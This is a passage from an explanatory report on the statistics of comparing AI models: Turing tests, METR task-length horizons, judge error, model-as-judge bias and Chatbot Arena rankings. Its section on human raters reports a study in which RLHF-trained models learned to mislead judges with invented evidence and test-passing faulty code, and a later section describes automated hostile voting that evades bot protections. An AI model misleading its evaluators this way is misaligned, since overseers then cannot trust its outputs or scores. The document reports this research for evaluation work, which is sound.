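Size is also an unreliable guide to which model is better at persuading. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, but by 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models with their developers' own post-training. So when a large and a small model score about the same, the most likely explanation is that they really are about equally persuasive. To check whether a format can detect more persuasive models, a developer would do better to test it on two versions with different post-training than on two sizes.

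### Five-minute Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether people could tell a machine from a human in a five-minute text conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026) followed his design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The researchers ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

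Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
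|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4o and ELIZA got nearly the same score, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Without the persona, even GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's overall pass rate from 36 to 73 percent, a far larger difference than the one between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 without the persona. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported similar results from an earlier experiment. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6 to 50 percent depending on its prompt, and ELIZA's pass rate of 22 percent was higher than GPT-3.5's with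 its best prompt.

The test can therefore produce large and reliable gaps, but they mostly reflect differences in something other than general capability. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often cited the witness's writing style to explain their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, which helps explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at it. This may be exactly what someone worried about AI systems impersonating people online wants to measure, but it makes the test unsuitable for finding out which of two models is more capable.

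To test whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and games of exactly 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 percent of the time, Llama with the persona 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Llama's lead over ELIZA was 39 points, compared with 37 points among Prolific participants in the shorter games. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama was so small that reliably detecting it would take about 3,700 games per model, and the study had about 150.

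Other studies seem to support longer tests, but they changed several things at once. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple two-minute version of the test but failed an enhanced five-minute version. The enhanced version also let the tester compare the AI with a person side by side, paid a bonus for correct answers and screened out inattentive participants. Any of these differences could explain the result. Rahimov and colleagues also describe an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 percent of the time. That experiment also differed from the five-minute tests in more than length.

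Longer material can even make the judgment harder. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated by AI, and asked which was real. Length had no significant overall effect. Accuracy was highest for discussions of eight comments and close to chance at 16, but only the result for eight was statistically significant, so the decline is uncertain. The researchers suspect that readers got tired or that the longer discussions had enough natural-sounding variety to hide that AI wrote them. These people were reading and couldn't ask questions, but anyone who judges a long transcript also has to stay attentive.

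### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Evaluators can control the length of a task more precisely for work such as programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a method for this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes people two hours.

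The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of t.

The formula shows why a set of short tasks stops distinguishing between models as they improve. If β is 1, models with horizons of 12 and 24 hours succeed on 92 and 96 percent of one-hour tasks, and the sample-size rule requires about 840 tasks per model to tell them apart. On 17-hour tasks, their success rates are 41 and 59 percent, and about 170 tasks per model are enough.

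METR had this problem in early 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, just below the bottom of that interval. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the task set was nearly saturated and that it had become very hard to distinguish capability levels in this range. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had only estimated, not measured, how long many of those took people.

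*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Longer tasks should separate the strongest models better, because those models pass nearly all the short ones.

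The update also included open-ended tasks that require judgment, and one was too hard to be informative. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If the score is the number of useful designs, every model gets zero and the task can't rank them. A graded score might still show which designs came closest to being useful.

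Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, replacing 3-minute tasks with 20-minute ones may barely help evaluators separate strong models.

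The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that plausible systematic errors in these times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that scales all horizons equally doesn't change which model ranks higher, so it matters more for interpreting a 12-hour horizon in practice than for comparing two models.

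The time limit is a separate choice, and it can change the ranking. Suppose one AI agent solves 60 percent of a set of tasks in the first hour and none after that, while another solves 10 percent of its remaining tasks every hour. The first agent leads by 60 to 10 percent with a one-hour limit, but the second leads by 92 to 60 percent with a 24-hour limit. With a nine-hour limit, they score 60 and 61 percent, and an evaluator who tested only that limit would conclude that two very different agents were equally capable. Reporting scores at several time limits avoids this mistake, and it takes little extra work if the evaluators save each agent's best work during the run.

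Longer tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours within a year. Having two specialists complete each of fifty tasks of that length would take about 9,600 hours.

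## Judges who cannot see the difference

Many tasks, such as drafting a legal argument or advising a manager, have no answer key, so a person or model has to judge how good the result is. If judges can't tell good answers from bad ones, weak and strong models get similar scores, even on tasks of the right difficulty.

### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose judges compare answers from two models, and the stronger model gives the better answer to a share 0.5 + δ of the prompts. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of its win rate from 50 percent. Each judge picks the truly better answer with probability q, whichever model wrote it. The stronger model wins a vote if it wrote the better answer and the judge noticed, or if it wrote the worse answer and the judge made a mistake. Its expected share of the votes is

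(0.5 + δ)q + (0.5 − δ)(1 − q) = 0.5 + (2q − 1)δ

Judge error therefore multiplies the margin by 2q − 1. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it rises by a factor of 1/(2q − 1)². The table applies this to a model that truly wins 60 percent of the time, at the 90 percent power used in the earlier sample-size rule.

| Judge's accuracy q | Expected share of votes | Votes needed |
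|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 260 |
| 90% | 58% | about 410 |
| 75% | 55% | about 1,050 |
| 60% | 52% | about 6,600 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The votes measure only the product (2q − 1)δ. A result of 52 percent could come from perfect judges and nearly equal models, or from poor judges and clearly different models. Evaluators need a separate estimate of q to distinguish these cases.

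The same thing happens when a judge marks single answers right or wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the measured gap between two models' scores is the true gap multiplied by J, the share of good answers the judge accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of answers. It accepted 85 percent of the answers that people called correct and 3 percent of those they called incorrect, so J was 0.82. With that judge, separating two models with true scores of 60 and 70 percent would take about 770 questions per model, compared with 473 for a judge that made no errors.

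A judge's overall accuracy can make this problem look smaller than it is, because only the tasks on which two models' results differ can separate them. Li shows that if the judge's errors depend only on the task and on whether the work is correct, the judge's accuracy on the tasks where the models differ determines how much the measured gap between them shrinks. If those tasks are harder to judge than the rest, the gap shrinks by more than the judge's overall accuracy suggests.

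### Errors that more votes do not remove

Some errors consistently favor one model. Suppose the stronger model gives the better answer to 60 percent of the prompts, but the weaker model's answer is always longer. The judges choose only by length in 20 percent of comparisons and pick the better answer in the other 80 percent. The stronger model then wins 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent of the votes. This looks like a tie after 100 votes, but after 10,000 it is strong statistical evidence that the weaker model is better, which is wrong.

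A judge's preference for confident language or neat layout also acts like random error if both models have the same style, because it favors neither of them. Evaluators can sometimes keep a bias from favoring either model, for instance by alternating which model's answer comes first.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still be biased enough to rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge who agrees with the truth at a rate r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. An agreement rate of 85 percent therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. This is the worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also describe how a complete reversal could happen. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly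 answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Li measured such errors by having three model judges assess software fixes from 35 AI coding agents, then comparing their verdicts with automatic test results. The agents included 20 pairs of successive versions, giving 60 combinations of judge and pair. In 32 of these, the judge's errors detectably favored one version. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the test results did not establish. In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

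The judges also accepted failed fixes more often when more capable agents wrote them. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight other agent configurations, where the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot. But these tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests reject some working fixes, so some of the "failed" fixes may have been correct. Li notes that human review of these fixes is still pending.

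### What human raters miss

An early warning came from attempts to copy ChatGPT cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

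Targeted tests gave different results. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The largest open model scored 20 percent before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15 percent afterwards. The model had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. For prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the share of imitation answers that were also lists rose from 13 to 81 percent. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent.

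The 70 percent figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the imitation models won. Two equally good models would reach 70 percent if raters called 40 percent of comparisons ties. Style may also have mattered more on the crowdworkers' prompts, which differed from those in the factual test. The ratings rose with the size of the underlying model, so the raters noticed some real differences. Still, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-organized answers.

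In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly, usually with a second model predicting the ratings. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The table compares judgments of the same model's work before and after RLHF.

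| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, general preference votes | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The share of answers that the judges approved rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share that was correct barely changed. Anyone who compared the two versions by human approval would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after RLHF.

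The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. One of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier version's program. The trained model's program was also harder to read. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer.

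These were small models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, and it learned to do that. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. The danger is therefore greatest when evaluators measure a model with much the same kind of judgment that developers used to train it.

### Careless, hostile and undecided voters

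Public websites that let visitors vote on models' answers have little control over who votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) simulated careless voting by replacing 10 percent of 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

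If 10 percent of votes are coin flips and the rest are correct, the formula gives a q of 0.95. This shrinks every margin by a tenth and should leave the order unchanged, so the five-place moves came from chance. Chance matters most when models are closely ranked and have few votes, and the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data.

Hostile votes consistently favor a chosen model. When they made up 10 percent of the total, they raised one model from 36th place to 29th and another from 21st to 17th. A developer could automate such voting with a program that recognizes its own model's answers. The researchers' detection method correctly identified at least 91 percent of a target model's answers and wrongly flagged at most 13 percent of other models' answers. They also showed that a program could get past the website's protections against bots, though in that test it cast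 only harmless tie votes.

Filtering out voters who disagree with others would not reliably solve the problem, because conscientious people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement was low on every quality, never exceeding 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This held even when they compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o. Questions like these may often have no truly better answer, and then the margin is small however good the judges are.

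### Models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges because human judging is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a format in which a model judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also score a single answer, but this may miss small differences between models. Some judges give only a verdict, while others first work out their own answer or write an analysis.

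A judge that can't solve a problem often can't recognize the right solution either. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if their two verdicts conflicted. The table compares the judges' success rates with how often the same models solved the problems themselves.

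| Model | Solved the problem | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall similarity does not hold in every subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59 percent of the problems but picked the correct answer in 75 percent of the pairs. In programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 percent of the problems but picked the correct answer in only 64 percent of the pairs. A score below 50 percent doesn't mean that a judge did worse than chance, because each pair required two verdicts, and a judge that flipped a coin for each would get both right in only a quarter of the pairs.

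Judges have improved a lot since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, an older collection of answers that human experts had compared. Judges had to give only one verdict per pair, which is an easier standard than the original one.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct choices on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
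| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 65.6% |

MT-Bench barely separates the judges, although JudgeBench shows that some are much better than others at recognizing a correct answer. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily pick Llama 3.3 70B, which is nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro by that measure but scores 30 points lower on JudgeBench.

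Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement is inflated by chance, so they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it. For choices between two equally common options, kappa equals 2q − 1, the factor by which judge error shrinks a margin, so 85 percent agreement would give 0.70. Their best judges reached only about 0.5 on MT-Bench. The raw rate excludes answers that people called ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

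Judges that give consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, but both strongly favored answers in one position. Earlier model judges were known to prefer longer answers, but this preference had nearly disappeared in all 21 judges.

The scores of 96 percent don't show that today's judges can assess today's best models, because GPT-4o wrote the answers in JudgeBench, and the best judges of 2026 are far more capable than that 2024 model. Judging answers from an equally capable model is harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3 percent of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8 percent of a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. Part of the drop comes from how they selected the pairs, since they used only questions that the model writing the answers sometimes got right and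 sometimes wrong.

### Judging a model stronger than the judge

Evaluators can correct a biased judge by getting true labels, for instance from experts, for a small random sample of answers. They measure the judge's error on that sample and use it to adjust the judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, each true label is then worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) true labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with the same kind of random samples.

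They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model under test answers correctly. The judge can then at best halve the number of true labels needed, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

For example, suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts are correct on 95. If the judge catches all five wrong answers, it must also reject five correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Each true label is then worth about 1.9 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead approves everything, its verdicts are still 95 percent correct, but they give no information about which answers are wrong.

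In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain from simple right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a far weaker one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they judge. It is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. For instance, if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

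A judge may save even less labeling when researchers compare two versions of a model, because both versions succeed on many of the same tasks. Li found that adding a judge to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5 percent, about as much as labeling nine more tasks would have.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates a model's score by accounting for how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. Evaluators need to measure those rates on the model they are testing. When Li corrected scores for new coding agents with rates measured on the previous versions, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

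### What helps a judge

A reference answer can make a hard judgment easy. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge that had the correct answers agreed with a human rater on 98 to 100 percent of responses to factual questions. References help people too. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers compared models' answers with official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their agreement was high (kappa of 0.88). However, the task didn't require specialized legal expertise, and the result doesn't prove that lawyers would have agreed with them.

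Giving a model judge a reference doesn't always help. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges often ignore a reference that conflicts with the answer they would otherwise accept. The researchers deliberately supplied false references, so the result doesn't show how often judges reject true ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges assessed news summaries better when given the original article, but adding a correct reference summary undid most of that improvement. Across seven benchmarks, the information given to a judge mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed at least tenfold.

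For open-ended work, evaluators can give the judge a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between a model judge's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62 on financial tasks, but the judge still overrated the models' work. This would not change the ranking if the judge overrated every model equally. However, the study excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 from one analysis because it showed significant bias when judging its own work.

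More time to think also helps model judges. On JudgeBench, o3-mini's success rose from 70.6 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9 percent at its highest. If we use those figures as q, the higher setting cuts the number of votes needed by more than half. Asking GPT-4o to write its own answer before judging, along with other changes to its instructions, raised its success from 50.9 to 56.6 percent. But *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge relying on its own answer may penalize correct answers when its own is wrong.

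How much a tool helps a judge depends on the checks it makes possible. The students in the RLHF experiment could run programs and write their own tests, but they typically wrote only a few simple ones, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed them. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes model judges that run explicit checks instead of relying only on the material they receive. These judges need tests that cover the ways a strong model is likely to fail.

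The evidence for debate between models is weaker. ChatEval, in which several models discuss the answers before reaching a verdict, succeeded on only 34 percent of JudgeBench pairs, while GPT-4o judging alone reached 56.6 percent. ChatEval is one early system, and conflicting verdicts counted as failures, so the result doesn't rule out better designs. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of ways to help human judges, including debate, had not tested those methods on subtle, misleading errors.

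Experts remain important where no reference exists. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took a Polish legal exam, and a model grader's marks differed substantially from those of human assessors. The paper reports that fluent, professional writing could hide serious errors of logic. But experts are not always the better judges. In *BriefMe* (2025), a small study of legal writing, reviewers rated the scores that a model judge and human assessors had given to summaries of arguments. The model's scores received an average rating of 4.6, compared with 2.4 to 4.2 for the individual human assessors. The model also justified each score in writing, which may have impressed the reviewers.

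Expert judgments are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, relied on human experts and warns that another group would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable. New experts also need to judge some of the old models' answers, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the change of judges.

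## Public arenas and what their rankings can resolve

A public arena is a website where visitors write their own prompts and vote on models' answers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It has collected more than nine million votes on text models, yet the ratings of its leading models are only a few points apart. The meaning of those gaps depends on how Arena turns votes into ratings and on what visitors ask.

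### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes how voting works. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players by the results of their matches. Each language model gets a strength θ, and model A beats model B with probability

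P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

This is the curve from item response theory with a = 1 and the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Two models that are never matched against each other can still be compared through shared opponents, but this takes about four times as many votes in total as matching them directly.

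Arena displays the strengths on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by D points should therefore win a share of votes equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Each rating also has a confidence interval. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the 95 percent interval extends about 680/√n points either way after n votes, which is about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 7 after 10,000. Mismatched opponents widen the interval, because a vote with a predictable result provides little information about either model.

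New models have fewer votes than old ones, which can distort the ranking. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to rarely played matches, which widens the intervals (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

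### What a gap in ratings means

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for the number of votes a comparison needs:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is again the preference margin. The formula applies the earlier sample-size rule to a single win rate, and 2.63 is 10.5 times 0.25, the variance of an even vote. The table uses the formula for direct votes between two models.

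| Lead in points | Predicted win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 1,270,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 134 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 39 |

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22 ranked 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of second place and 34 ahead of fifteenth. It should therefore win about 51 percent of votes against the second model and 55 percent against the fifteenth.

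Chance alone doesn't explain why the leaders are so close. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 43,000, enough for an interval of about 3 points either way. New models have fewer votes, but their intervals shrink as more arrive, while the gaps between models' scores may stay small. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February. Gemini 3.8 Flash was four points behind Fable 5.2, although it cost about 1 cent per task and Fable 5.2 cost 24 cents.

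Arena presents this leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat, and these models may be about equally good at that. Models can also get similar ratings despite a large difference on a small share of the prompts.

### How ordinary prompts dilute a difference

Suppose two models differ on only a share s of the prompts, and voters choose at random on the rest, such as "hello" or "what is cake". If the better model's margin is δ on the prompts where they differ, its overall margin is sδ, and the number of votes needed to tell the models apart grows with 1/s².

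The table shows a model that wins 80 percent of votes on the prompts that matter, so δ is 0.30. The last column assumes judges who pick the better answer 75 percent of the time, which halves the margin again and quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Share of prompts that matter | Overall win rate | Lead in points | Votes, perfect judges | Votes, judges right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
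| 100% | 80% | 241 | about 29 | about 117 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 | about 117 | about 470 |
| 20% | 56% | 42 | about 731 | about 2,900 |
| 5% | 51.5% | 10 | about 11,700 | about 46,800 |

The overall and points columns assume perfect judges. No existing arena is large enough to detect an advantage in a rare skill. If one prompt in a thousand tests a skill and the better model wins every vote on those prompts, detecting its advantage takes about 10.5 million votes, more than Arena has collected for all 427 models.

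Dilution also makes a small lead hard to interpret. A lead of 7 points could mean that one model wins 51 percent of votes on every kind of prompt, or that it wins 80 percent on about 3 percent of prompts and is no better on the rest. The difference matters a great deal to someone who mostly writes prompts of that rare kind.

Sorting the prompts helps more than collecting extra votes. In the 20 percent example, an evaluator who could identify the relevant prompts would need only 29 votes on them, and about 146 votes across all prompts would include that many. Discarding the other four fifths of the votes would make the comparison five times as efficient. More generally, keeping only a share s of the votes helps if it multiplies the margin by more than 1/√s.

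### How many votes real comparisons need

Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median margin was 0.321, large enough to detect with about 26 votes. But six pairs, or 17.6 percent, had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median pair of those needed about 506 votes. Lee concludes that when people's votes show no difference between two models, the usual reason may be too few votes rather than equal quality.

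Today's leading models are much closer together than the typical pair in that sample. On the November leaderboard, the predicted margin between first and fifteenth place is 0.049, so all 105 pairs among the top 15 fall below Lee's threshold of 0.10.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before paying for a full study. If a model wins 56 percent of 50 pilot votes, the rule gives about 731 votes for the full comparison. This estimate is very rough because a win rate from 50 votes is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A pilot of this size can reveal a large difference but can't distinguish a 56 percent win rate from an even contest.

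Lee's main analysis drops ties, which made up 11.4 percent of votes for the median pair and 21.1 percent when the margin was 0.10 or less. Counting each tie as half a vote for both models lowered the margin at the tenth percentile from 0.133 to 0.105, and Lee infers that such comparisons need more votes. But counting ties this way also makes the average result less variable. Once the calculation allows for this, counting ties requires about the same total number of votes, including ties, as dropping them.

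A tie button can undo much of the harm from dilution. If visitors in the 20 percent example declared a tie whenever the answers were equally good, about 146 votes would be enough instead of 731. The harm comes from visitors who pick a winner anyway, either at random or because they prefer one answer's style.

Choosing prompts carefully should reduce dilution, because it can exclude questions that every model answers well. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, which has 80 fixed questions, and found that results for the same pair of models varied about 1.5 times as much across prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. That figure is weak evidence, because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair, too few to distinguish a real difference between prompts from chance. MT-Bench, with 50 votes per pair, gave clearer results, but its median margin was 0.285, slightly smaller than Arena's, and three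 of its 15 pairs were also nearly tied.

Lee also tested a plan that collects a few votes on every type of prompt and the rest on the types where the models seem to differ most. The plan didn't help on average in a replay of past Arena votes. But the test grouped prompts only by broad categories, such as language, which may have little to do with where models differ.

### Hard prompts, expert prompts and style

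Arena has had more success sorting prompts by difficulty. In May 2024, Li, Chiang and Dunlap introduced a separate ranking for hard prompts, still based on people's votes for the better answer. They had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. About 20 percent met at least six. "Hello" met none, while a request for a hydroponic nutrient recipe with exact amounts met six.

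The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts but fell well behind on the hard ones. Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama-3-70B-Instruct on hard prompts. The team also limited how often the most common prompts, mostly greetings, could count, which removed about 8.6 percent of all votes.

By November 2025 the hard category included about a third of all prompts, so Arena added a stricter one, Arena Expert, with only 5.5 percent. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares ratings on general and expert prompts from the following month:

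| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

Grok's 5-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.7 percent, which by the rule takes about 50,800 votes to detect. Opus's 105-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64.7 percent, which takes 122. Dilution alone would shrink Opus's lead but not reverse it, so voters must also have slightly preferred Grok on ordinary prompts.

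This pair is an extreme example because Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. The median gain was 15 points among models that reason before answering, while other models had a median loss of 9. The expert ranking uses 5.5 percent of the votes, which makes its intervals about four times as wide, so it separates two models better only if the gap between them grows more than about fourfold.

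Arena has also created rankings for eight groups of occupations, including medicine, law and government, and mathematics. Limiting a ranking to one subject doesn't guarantee a larger gap between models. In the software category, Arena reported ratings of 1,549 and 1,548 for the top two models in November 2026. Detecting a true gap of one point would take about 1.3 million votes directly comparing those two models, while the category had 3.1 million votes in total.

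Sorting prompts doesn't stop voters from rewarding length or attractive formatting. Arena's style control adjusts for this by adding style differences to the Bradley–Terry fit. If a model leads by 50 points and the fit attributes 35 of them to its longer answers, its adjusted lead is 15. The adjustment can go too far, because when a longer answer wins by giving more useful information, the fit may count part of its quality as style.

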